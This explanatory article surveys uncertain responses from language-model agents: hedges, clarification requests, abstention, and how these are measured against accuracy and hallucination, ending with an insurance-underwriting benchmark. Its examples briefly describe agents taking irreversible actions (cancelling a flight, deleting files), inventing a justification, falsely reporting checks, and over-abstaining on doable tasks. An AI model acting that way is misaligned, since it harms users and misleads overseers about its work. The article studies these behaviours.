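# Uncertain and hedged responses from language-model agents: how often they occur and how they relate to accuracy and hallucination

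## What counts as an uncertain response from an agent?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling other programs, such as search engines, databases or booking systems, and reading what they return. Each of these requests is known as a tool call. Agents already do work ranging from sorting email to cyber espionage, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

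An uncertain response is any reply in which an agent shows doubt. The agent may qualify its answer, state a level of confidence, ask the user a question, or say that it will not answer or act. Agents often lack information they need because a request leaves out a detail, a search returns nothing, or two documents disagree, and they may then either guess or show doubt. Showing doubt helps users only if it marks the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If an agent expresses doubt about every answer or about none, users can't tell from its replies which answers to check.

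### How a run differs from a single answer

Researchers study this behaviour through the trace, the full record of one run, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. The guide adds that testing an agent means testing the model together with its harness, the software that passes it inputs and manages its tool calls.

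*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a chain of actions and observations. The actions include looking something up, asking the user a question, calling a function and planning the next step. The observations are what comes back, such as a database entry or the user's reply. The agent can see the whole conversation log, but it learns what the database holds only through tool calls. Uncertainty at the start of a run is therefore provisional. If a traveller has not named a budget, an immediate answer would suffer from that uncertainty, but the agent can ask and may have resolved it before booking.

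An agent can also do damage during a run that reporting the problem afterward does not undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's tools by this risk into lookup tools, which only read, verify tools, which check a condition, and commit tools, which change something. It describes agents told to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancel first and then find no suitable seat. They report the problem accurately, but the flight is already cancelled. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives a simpler example, in which a user asks for help to "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

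Reasons for doubt also appear at different times. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 263 pairs of test tasks. In 166 of the pairs, the agent could spot the reason to hold back by reading the request or the list of tools, before doing anything. In the other 97, the agent can discover the reason only by using the tools, so it has to stop partway through work that looked straightforward at first.

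### One request, several endings

In a hypothetical case, an assistant has access to a traveller's calendar, past bookings and a reservation system. The traveller writes, "book the usual hotel for the Berlin trip". The assistant looks up earlier trips and finds three stays at each of two hotels, the Linden and the Spree.

| What the agent does | What the traveller reads | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Books the Linden without comment | "Done. You have a room in Berlin." | A guess, with no uncertain response |
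| Books the Linden and mentions the doubt | "I booked the Linden, though you have stayed at the Spree just as often." | Hedge |
| Looks for more evidence | Nothing yet | Tool calls, with no uncertain response so far |
| Asks before it books | "Do you mean the Linden or the Spree?" | Clarification request |
| Books nothing and explains why | "I could not tell which hotel you meant, so I made no booking." | Abstention |
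| Books the Linden and makes up a reason | "I booked the Linden, your company's preferred hotel." | Hallucination, since no record mentions a preferred hotel |

On these records, the silent booking has an even chance of being right, but it rests on a choice that the traveller never sees. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of questions that leave out what they refer to, makes the point that in plain question answering, a model that answers such a question has picked a referent. The invented company preference is worse than the silent guess because it gives the traveller a false reason not to question the booking.

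After looking for more evidence, an agent still reaches one of the other endings. The calendar may show that all the meetings are next door to the Spree, in which case the agent can book the Spree with little doubt left to express. A reader who saw only the last message, and not the trace, would find no hedge or question and could mistake a careful run for a careless one.

Studies disagree about whether a response counts as uncertain when an agent expresses doubt but acts anyway. Liu and colleagues define abstention as an explicit refusal or a clarification request at the end of the run, with the critical action left undone. By this definition, an agent that makes a booking while voicing doubt has not abstained, nor has one that stops partway without explanation. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, study factual questions and put "I don't know" and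 "I am not sure but maybe" in a single class, expressed uncertainty. Each grouping suits its setting. In question answering, the hedge reaches the reader along with the answer and can still stop them from relying on it, whereas a hedge that arrives after a non-refundable booking is too late to prevent the charge. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, because the same reply can count as uncertain in one and as an unqualified failure in another.

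An agent can also be too cautious. If the records had shown six stays at the Linden and none anywhere else, asking which hotel the traveller meant would have been a nuisance, and refusing to book would have been over-abstention, which means declining a task that the agent could have done. Liu and colleagues therefore pair each task that calls for restraint with a near-identical one that the agent should simply carry out, because otherwise an agent that always asks would look the safest.

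### Doubt about the request and doubt about the facts

The Berlin request is ambiguous, or underspecified, because it lacks a detail that the agent needs to choose between two actions. Ambiguity is different from ignorance. If the traveller had written "book the Linden", the agent would know what the traveller wanted but might not know whether the Linden had a room that night. The traveller probably wouldn't know either, so asking would not help, but the agent could find out with one query to the reservation system.

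Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give a formal reason why knowledge does not cure underspecification. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the model's response, and $t_1, t_2, \dots$ the tasks that the user may have in mind. Write $w_i$ for the probability, given the conversation, that the user means task $t_i$. For a finite list of tasks, their formula becomes

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(y \mid t_i) .$$

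The probability of a response is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by how likely it is that the user meant each one. Kirchhof and colleagues write this for an unknown task and treat a missing detail as a second form of underspecification, but the same arithmetic applies to the two hotels, each with a weight of 0.5. If the agent knows exactly which reservation to make for each hotel, every $P(y \mid t_i)$ is 0 or 1, and the result is still an even split. A larger model or a fuller database of hotels improves $P(y \mid t_i)$ but doesn't change the weights, whereas a two-word reply from the traveller raises one of them to 1.

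Ordinary questions often leave doubt about what the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country. They cite earlier work by Min and colleagues that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries. For a single question and answer, Oh and colleagues write the total uncertainty as $U(O_0) + U(A_1 \mid O_0)$, where the first term is the uncertainty about the question and the second is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is fixed. They observe that most existing methods estimate only the second term. A system that uses such a method could report high confidence in its answer even when it has misunderstood the question.

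In most cases, then, the agent should ask the user about an unclear request and search for missing facts. But searching also helps with an ambiguous request when the records contain evidence of what the user wants, as the calendar did above. Asking fails when the user does not have the missing detail, which Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge can happen. The two kinds of doubt can also turn into each other. If the traveller answers "whichever one I stayed at last", the ambiguity becomes a question of fact, and the booking history resolves it. Kirchhof and colleagues use such shifts to argue against the traditional division of uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, because in a conversation the division depends on whether the agent has another question to ask.

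Asking and searching both have drawbacks. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that an agent that asks too many questions loses the user's interest, while one that never asks must either cover every possibility in a long, vague answer or fill the gap with its own assumptions. Searching takes time and money. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that a model that cannot gauge its own uncertainty cannot determine when a search is worthwhile, so it will search too often or too rarely. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* similarly states that an agent must be able to recognize when to stop and ask for clarification if it is to act on what people want.

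### Accuracy and the competing definitions of hallucination

Accuracy is the share of correct answers or completed tasks among all those assigned. An agent that declines a task gets no credit, even if declining was sensible. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting attempted accuracy, the share of correct answers among the questions the model tried to answer. A model can avoid every false statement by refusing whenever it is less than certain, so readers need both figures to see what it loses by refusing.

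Hallucination is harder to define. Broadly, it is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, but published definitions differ. The widest counts every error as a hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, defines a set of correct responses to each question and calls any response outside that set a hallucination, whatever its tone. The survey acknowledges that this formal rule would even count a response with the right content if the set did not include it in that form.

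Other definitions depend on whether a claim is supported. A second survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), refers to unfaithful information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable". Under this definition, a hallucination could happen to be true. If the company did prefer the Linden, the made-up reason in the table would be correct but still unsupported. A related distinction separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict a text given to the model, from extrinsic ones, which are false about the world. An agent can produce both kinds because it reads documents and also draws on its training.

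A third group of definitions is based on how confidently an error is stated. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word "confabulation", which its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". NIST's longer description also includes output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements, so its definition restricts tone more than subject matter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) similarly describes "overconfident, plausible falsehoods" as a special case of error. Yona and colleagues go furthest and call an appropriately hedged error a hypothesis for the user to consider.

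Suppose the agent writes "I think the Linden is your usual hotel, but you have stayed at the Spree as often", and the traveller meant the Spree. That sentence is a hallucination under the every-error definition but not under the confidence definitions. A definition by support would probably accept it too, because the records support everything in it except the tentative guess. The confidence definitions depend heavily on the hedge being "appropriate". A disclaimer at the end of every message would technically pass the confidence test but leave the traveller no better informed, so Yona and colleagues require the hedge to reflect the model's actual state on that particular answer.

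A hallucination rate means little without its definition and denominator, because both change the number. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 20. Its accuracy is 60% and its attempted accuracy is 75%. If five of the wrong answers include a fair hedge, the hallucination rate is 20% of all questions when every error counts and 15% when only confident errors count. As a share of the 80 attempted questions, the rates are 25% and just under 19%.

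Researchers do not consistently separate uncertainty from hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They found that 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error and 23% treated detecting it as distinct from estimating uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, but only four said that their own work had done so. The survey is small, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even the strict definition can include uncertain responses when it is applied. Kim and colleagues put each question to the model in many wordings, and they label it a hallucination if the model fails at first but gets it right under another wording. Read literally, this rule would include a model that first replied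 "I don't know" and later answered correctly.

### Declining for lack of knowledge and refusing harm

A model may also decline because the request is dangerous or illegal. If the traveller asked the assistant to pay for the room with a stolen card, its refusal would not express uncertainty, because it would understand the request and have all the facts it needed. Liu and colleagues make this distinction between their benchmark and safety tests, which measure whether agents refuse openly malicious goals. Their benchmark covers well-meant tasks that an agent should still not carry out.

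The benchmark's definition of abstention covers holding back from actions that would be harmful, as well as from those that would be incorrect or that the evidence does not justify. Two of the benchmark's eight scenarios, high stakes and emergent risk, have names that suggest possible damage more than missing information. An agent can abstain in those cases while knowing exactly what the user wants. The benchmark therefore measures restraint in general, including admissions of ignorance.

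## How are uncertain responses detected and scored?

Researchers can detect uncertain responses by examining the wording of a reply, asking the model to rate its confidence numerically, running the model several times and comparing the results, or reading the log of its tool calls. These methods detect different kinds of doubt, and each misses some.

### Searching for fixed phrases

The simplest method is a program that searches each reply for words on a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives its full list: words beginning with "seem" or "appear", the verbs "might", "could" and "may", the adverbs "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably" and "likely", and the adjectives "unclear" and "uncertain". The program matches whole words, so "maybe" does not count as "may", and it ignores a match if a negation such as "not" or "never" appears in the three words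 before it.

This list would do badly on the Berlin hotel replies in the previous section. It would miss the hedge "I booked the Linden, though you have stayed at the Spree just as often" and the question "Do you mean the Linden or the Spree?" because neither contains any of the listed words. It would match the abstention "I could not tell which hotel you meant", but only because of "could", which here refers to ability, not likelihood. It would also match "You may check in from 3 p.m.", which expresses no doubt.

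The researchers chose the word list for short explanations of moral judgements, and it may work well there. They also left quotations in the text because their models rarely quoted anything. But an agent that reports search results often quotes and paraphrases, and the list would count a sentence such as "the hotel's website warns that rooms may be unavailable" as the agent's own hedge.

A longer list of hedges helps only partly, because models phrase doubt in so many ways. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to sort extracted hedges into standard forms, merging "could possibly" with "could potentially be" but keeping "probably" apart from "possibly" because they express different levels of confidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measures expressed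 certainty directly. People rated model replies as showing weak, moderate or strong certainty, and the researchers then trained a separate classifier to imitate each rater and took the majority vote. These ratings separate a slight reservation from a near-admission of ignorance, which a count of hedges would treat the same.

### Using a language model as the judge

An LLM judge can recognize doubt even when a reply contains no hedging words. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as a judge in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, a study of models that keep searching when a search cannot help. For questions that have no answer, the judge decides whether the reply is an abstention and can respond only "Yes" or "No". In a search task, the model abstains if it "stops search attempts and states that the question is fundamentally unanswerable", but not if it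 voices doubt and carries on searching or answering. Asking for clarification or correcting a false premise also counts as abstention. For example, "Leopards don't have wings" is an abstention when the question is how fast leopards with wings fly.

A separate rubric applies to the questions that do have answers. Under it, "hedging and guessing are permissible" as long as the reply contains the whole correct answer and nothing that contradicts it. A wrong answer is marked wrong even if the model phrases it tentatively, so the resulting accuracy figure doesn't measure hedging.

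Rubrics differ in how they treat hedges. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its rubric discusses a reply in which the model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The expected answer is Ginet, yet the rubric classes the reply as "not attempted" because the model admits it doesn't know. Xie and colleagues' rubric, by contrast, accepts "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as a correct answer about Barack Obama's children. The first reply is weaker because it names two candidates, but the stated reason for its grade is the admission. A model that habitually opens with "I'm not sure, but" could therefore have its answers graded as correct under one rubric and as not attempted under the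 other.

Judge models also make mistakes. Xie and colleagues compared three judges and found that pairs of them agreed on 92.3% of abstention labels on average. When a person labelled 100 replies to unanswerable questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with that person on only 84. Models can make the same mistakes as each other, so agreement with the person is the better guide to how far to trust the labels. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge saw an abstention where the person saw none, which would raise the measured abstention rate by about four points overall. That estimate is rough because it comes from one annotator and 100 replies, but it is a reason to be cautious about differences of a few points between models.

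### Stated confidence and repeated samples

Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is. Kim and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%, and found that the models gave high scores to many of their wrong answers. When the models said they did not know, the score was almost always near zero. The scores therefore added little to what the wording already showed, and did not help detect errors that the models stated without doubt.

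Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times. If the answers differ, the model is probably uncertain. This method doesn't require the model to report its own uncertainty, and it can reveal doubt behind a reply that sounds certain. It fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. It also raises false alarms in agent tasks, where several different actions may be equally good. For example, two runs may book different flights that would both satisfy the traveller. Oh and colleagues list this difficulty among the field's open problems.

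Oh and colleagues compare three ways to measure a model's confidence: sampling its answer repeatedly, asking it for a number, and using the probabilities it assigned to its own words as it wrote them. These probabilities are produced along with the answer and have a clear mathematical meaning, but the companies behind most leading models do not consistently release them. Repeated sampling works on any model, but an agent may take dozens of turns to finish a task, and repeating the whole task many times becomes too expensive. Asking for a number also works on any model and adds almost no expense, but no theory guarantees that the number is meaningful. They add that stated confidence becomes inflated as an agent's conversation history grows longer.

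All three estimates can indicate uncertainty when the user sees no sign of doubt. A system might give conflicting answers in nine runs out of ten and still send the traveller one confident message. Sampling and word probabilities measure uncertainty that the model may not have expressed, so a study that relies on them does not show how often agents hedge or decline.

### Checking the tool log

For tasks that change something, such as making a booking, a reviewer or a short program can check the log of tool calls to see whether the agent acted, and compare the log with the final message. Under Liu and colleagues' definition of abstention, the agent abstained only if the log contains no booking and the message declines or asks a question. The same comparison can reveal a false report, such as a claim to have checked a calendar that the agent never opened.

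The log does not show why an agent failed to act. An agent may have made no booking because it was unsure, because the reservation system crashed, or because it reached its step limit. The log is also of little use for factual questions, where the answer is the only outcome. A sound check therefore needs both the log and the message. Xie and colleagues' rubric comes close to using both, since it includes whether the model stopped searching, but its template gives the judge only the question, the reference answers and the model's answer. The judge cannot confirm that the model stopped searching unless the searches appear in the answer.

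### Accuracy and hallucination: the case of GPT-5.5

The scores are fractions calculated from the label given to each reply. In Jackson and colleagues' test, the model has no search engine or other tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts its responses to 6,000 questions into $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ declined, for a total of $N = c+p+i+a$.

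A model's accuracy can be far higher than its index on the same benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page lists GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, with an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20 at its highest reasoning setting. The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model answered about 37 of every 100 questions incorrectly and declined or only partly answered about six.

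| Score | Formula | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $c/N$ | 57% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | $i/N$ | about 37% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | $i/(p+i+a)$ | 37/43, about 86% |
| AA-Omniscience Index | $100 \times (c-i)/N$ | 20 |

GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions it did not answer correctly. Out of every 100 questions, there were about 43 of these. The model gave a false answer to about 37 of them, and on the other six it declined to answer or gave a nearly correct answer. Because the rate excludes correct answers, it is much higher than the share of false answers among all questions, which is about 37%, or among the questions the model attempted, which is at most about 39%.

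Because the two published scores are rounded, the rate could be anywhere between about 83% and 89%. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a news article on the model's release, gives 85.53%, though for the second-highest reasoning setting. The article also states the denominator, which is missing from a headline figure of 86%.

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so it can be misleading in both directions. Suppose a later model answered 80 questions correctly and 19 incorrectly, and declined one. Its hallucination rate would be 95%, higher than GPT-5.5's, even though it made about half as many errors. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate of just 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, with an accuracy of 16%. Those figures imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, more than the 16 correct ones. A definite answer from Haiku on this test was more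 likely to be wrong than one from GPT-5.5, despite Haiku's much lower hallucination rate.

The hypothetical model in the previous section, with 20 wrong answers and 20 refusals in 100 questions, would have a hallucination rate of 50% under this formula.

Under the index, a model with probability $q$ of being right scores $q-(1-q) = 2q-1$ points on average by answering and zero by declining, so guessing raises its expected score only when $q$ is above one half. Under accuracy alone, any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. Jackson and colleagues consider deducting half a point for each error instead of a full point, which would lower the threshold to one third. They also acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they first tested, though the highest refusal rate was 58%. The index is best read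 alongside accuracy because a score near zero can come from constant refusal or from equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

### Scoring the confidence itself

The scores above treat an answer as either given or withheld. When a model states a level of confidence, researchers can test whether the level is right. The usual aim is calibration, which *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes as aligning a model's predicted probability with the true likelihood that it is correct. To measure the gap, researchers sort answers into groups with similar stated confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

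$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr| ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average stated confidence. Here $N$ is the number of answers with a stated confidence.

Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 35 are correct, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 30 are correct. Its confidence is 20 points too high in the first group and matches its accuracy in the second, so the calibration error averages 10 points. The model could reduce this error to zero by stating 65% confidence for every answer, since 65 of the 100 are correct, but its confidence would then not help a user decide which answers to check.

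A score called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) detects this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}}) .$$

An AUROC of 1 means that the uncertainty scores perfectly separate wrong answers from right ones, and 0.5 is chance level. The model that always states 65% scores 0.5. The original model scores about 0.55, which is hardly better, although its calibration error of 10 points might have looked respectable. AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. A model that states 99% for its right answers and 98% for its wrong ones scores 1, even though it is far too confident in the wrong ones.

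AUROC also works when replies are marked only as hedged or not hedged. It then equals 0.5 plus half of the hedging rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right answers, so the difference is taken first and then halved. For example, a model that hedges on 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has an AUROC of 0.65. A model that hedges equally often on both has an AUROC of 0.5, even if it hedges often.

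### Rephrasing the question to sort the errors

None of these scores distinguishes a model that lacks a fact from one that has it but fails to produce it. Kim and colleagues use their rewordings of each question to separate the two. If the first answer is wrong or uncertain, they try paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, none of which adds a hint. The results place each failed question in one of three classes:

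- A recoverable error, which they call a semantic illusion, is a failure where at least one of the other versions produces the correct answer.
- A persistent error, or confabulation, is a failure where every version produces a wrong answer with no sign of doubt.
- Expressed uncertainty covers the remaining failures, where no version produces the correct answer but at least one produces a hedge or an "I don't know".

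Kim and colleagues count only recoverable and persistent failures as hallucinations. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two small models without access to tools, on factual questions. When the instructions simply asked for an answer, 62% of failures were recoverable, 36% were persistent and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the recoverable share was almost unchanged at 64%, but persistent errors fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Most of the persistent errors therefore came from models that would express uncertainty if the instructions invited it.

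One uncertain reply among many confident errors is enough to put a question in the third class, so the 32% overstates the share of failures in which a user who asked once would have seen any doubt. Similarly, a question counts as recoverable if just one paraphrase produces the right answer. For the typical recoverable question, only 17% of paraphrases did so with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Further paraphrases can move a question from persistent to recoverable but never back, so Kim and colleagues treat the persistent share as an upper limit on what the model does not know. They found that the labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases.

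The scheme shows which errors each detection method misses. Methods that rely on the model's words were best at flagging expressed uncertainty and worst at flagging persistent errors, which contain no words of doubt. Methods that read the model's internal activity did best on persistent errors, while those that compare repeated samples did best at correcting recoverable ones. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50% of the persistent errors that remained after the invitation and 31% of the replies that expressed uncertainty, though these averages are imprecise because the detectors varied widely. A detector can still get a good overall score largely by flagging replies in which the model has already told the user that it does not know.

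Applying the scheme to agents would take a lot of work. Ten paraphrases require ten complete runs of a task, and someone must restore the database after each run so that its bookings do not affect the next run.

### Why one number cannot describe a whole run

An agent's run contains many decisions, and Oh and colleagues propose a way to account for the uncertainty in each. Their formula for a run of $T$ turns is

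$$U(\text{run}) = U(E_0,O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[\,U(A_i \mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i,E_i)\,\bigr] .$$

The first term is the uncertainty in the task and the user's opening request. For each turn $i$, the formula then adds the uncertainty about the agent's action $A_i$ and about the resulting observation $O_i$, such as the user's reply or a search result. $E_i$ is the conversation log and the database state at that point. The agent's question to the user adds a turn to the sum, but a clear reply makes later actions less uncertain. The formula can therefore represent a drop in uncertainty during a run, which a single rating of the final answer cannot.

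The confidence score for a whole run depends on how a system combines the scores for each step. Suppose that an agent booking a trip takes ten steps and is 95% confident in nine of them, but only 50% confident in its choice of hotel. The average confidence is about 91%, which hides the one decision that the traveller needed to know about. The lowest is 50%. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, the chance that the whole run succeeds is about 32%. All three figures would be the same whether or not the agent later asked the traveller which hotel to book.

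Early tests suggest that such averages are poor predictors of whether a run will succeed. Oh and colleagues tested two measures based on word probabilities, along with stated confidence, on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They averaged each measure over a run and compared it with the outcome. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.47 to 0.66 for Kimi-K2.5. The 0.66 comes from telecom tasks, where only 3.5% of runs failed, so it is based on few failures. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

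*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in runs of up to 50 steps by four models. Pooling all the runs hid overconfidence at later stages, which the researchers saw only when they separated the results by length. They propose measuring calibration error at set checkpoints during the run. They also found that confidence estimates drawn from the agent's own responses did not consistently beat a simple baseline.

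Testing an agent's confidence at checkpoints requires correctness labels for the steps within a run, which few benchmarks provide. Of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed, only four score every turn. Most score a run only at the end, partly because a run can exceed a hundred steps and labelling each by hand is slow. Researchers can use those benchmarks to test whether an agent's confidence predicted the final result, but not whether its confidence dropped at the step where the run went wrong.

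## What did the insurance underwriting benchmark find about uncertainty and accuracy?

UNDERWRITE tests language-model agents in a simulated insurance office. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 300 tasks. They reported how often each model's final answer was correct, how often its tool calls failed, how often it asked a question the user could not answer, and how often it named insurance products the company does not sell. The researchers all work at Snorkel AI, a company that builds data for training and testing AI models.

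In the benchmark, an "uncertain response" is a reply from the simulated user, not from the agent. The benchmark does not count the agent's own hedges, stated confidence or refusals. Its figures therefore measure how agents perform when the user lacks an answer, which is only indirect evidence about whether agents express doubt at the right time.

### The simulated office

An underwriter decides whether an insurer should cover an applicant, and on what terms. In UNDERWRITE, the agent assists an underwriter at a fictional insurer of small businesses. Snorkel AI's *Evaluating AI agents for insurance underwriting* (2025) names the insurer as All National Insurance. In the six types of task, the underwriter asks whether the insurer wants this kind of business (an "appetite check"), whether the applicant counts as a small business, which industry code fits the applicant, which other products to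 offer, what policy limits to set, or what deductibles to set.

The agent can read the company's guidelines and query a database of nine tables. Dsouza and colleagues made both awkward to use, as company records often are. Several tools return overlapping information, and their descriptions do not explain how to choose between them. Some tables hold different editions of the same industry codes. To decide whether an applicant is a small business, for example, the agent needs the applicant's code from the 2012 edition, but it can look up only the 2022 code directly. It has to convert the code through two other tables, use the result to check whether the limit applies to revenue or number of employees, and then get the applicant's figure from the underwriter.

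GPT-4.1 plays the underwriter. It has roughly the information a short online application would contain, such as the applicant's name, location, revenue, payroll, number of employees and a description of the business. Its instructions limit it to two pieces of information per reply because, without that limit, it tended to give everything at once, and the agents would not have had to ask for anything. A run can last up to 50 turns.

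Professional underwriters reviewed the tasks and accepted 55% of the first batch as realistic, then 88% after revisions. The benchmark uses only the tasks they accepted. The underwriters also reviewed sample conversations, and the researchers adjusted the simulated underwriter until the acceptance rate passed 90%. These reviews are good evidence that the work resembles real underwriting, but they did not test whether the count of uncertain responses measures what it is meant to.

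### What an "I do not know" means

The simulated underwriter is told to reply "I do not know" to any question it cannot answer. A program searches each trace for that phrase. Dsouza and colleagues use the count to estimate how often an agent asks inappropriate questions, and therefore how well it gets relevant information from the user.

Searching for a fixed phrase is more reliable here than it would be for an agent's hedges, because the simulated user has been told which words to use. Judging the agent from the matches is harder, because the count includes both irrelevant questions and sensible ones about details missing from the application. Snorkel AI's 2025 account of the same dataset describes the underwriter's information as "occasionally incomplete", so some of the unanswered questions were probably reasonable.

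The count also depends on how many questions an agent asks. An agent that never consults the underwriter cannot receive an "I do not know", even if it guesses every missing fact. In Snorkel AI's 2025 tests, models that took more turns with the underwriter tended to be more accurate. However, one model averaged seven turns and still answered only about 55% of tasks correctly because it struggled to ask the right questions. Dividing the number of unanswerable questions by the number of questions asked would separate poor questioning from frequent questioning, but the paper gives only the average count per run.

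### Accuracy and unanswerable questions across 13 models

A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged each final answer against a reference answer. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on more than 95% of 100 held-out traces.

| Model | Correct answers | Unanswerable questions per run | Unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.3% | 0.28 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 0.20 | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 83.3% | 0.33 | 9.3% |
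| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.3% | 0.15 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 73.7% | 0.29 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 73.3% | 0.29 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 1.61 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 71.7% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.0% | 1.13 | 14.3% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 56.7% | 0.41 | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 47.0% | 1.53 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 30.0% | 0.48 | 5.7% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 30.0% | 0.29 | 24.3% |

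Sonnet 4.5 and GPT OSS 120B asked almost the same number of unanswerable questions, but one was right three times as often as the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked more than five times as many as Qwen3 Coder and was about as accurate. Three models averaged more than one such question per run, and the other ten averaged between 0.15 and 0.48.

Across the 13 models, the more accurate ones tended to ask fewer unanswerable questions, but only weakly, with a Pearson correlation of about −0.23 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.69 to 0.37. Leaving out GPT-5 Nano weakens the correlation to −0.08, while leaving out either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT OSS 120B strengthens it to −0.38.

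The rank correlation between the two measures is stronger, at about −0.54, and is less influenced by the three models with very high counts. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the table is compatible with a moderate tendency for better models to ask fewer unanswerable questions, or with no tendency at all.

Unfinished runs also complicate the comparison. The software stopped a conversation if the agent sent an empty message or showed the user computer code, and GPT OSS 120B failed to finish almost a quarter of its runs. If those runs all counted as wrong, the model's accuracy was 30% overall but about 40% on the runs it finished. Ending early also left it less time to ask unanswerable questions, so its low count of them does not necessarily mean it asked good questions.

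The paper's text gives Sonnet 4.5 a score of 88.3%, while its main table gives 90.3%, a difference of six tasks out of 300. Sonnet 4.5 ranks first either way, and the difference is within sampling error. The text also says that Sonnet 4.5 drew an above-average rate of uncertain replies, but the table shows 0.28 per run, half the average of 0.56 across the models. The text may be referring to the share of runs with at least one uncertain reply, which can rank models differently from the average count, though the paragraph making the claim cites the table.

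### Which runs went wrong?

Dsouza and colleagues also calculated correlations across individual runs, separately for each type of task. These can show whether a particular run was more likely to fail when the underwriter didn't know something, which a comparison of models cannot.

| Type of task | Correctness and "I do not know" replies | Correctness and invented products |
|---|---|---|
| Appetite check | −0.15 | 0.00 |
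| Small business eligibility | −0.06 | not given |
| Deductibles | −0.02 | −0.17 |
| Industry classification | −0.29 | not given |
| Product recommendations | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| Policy limits | 0.02 | −0.11 |

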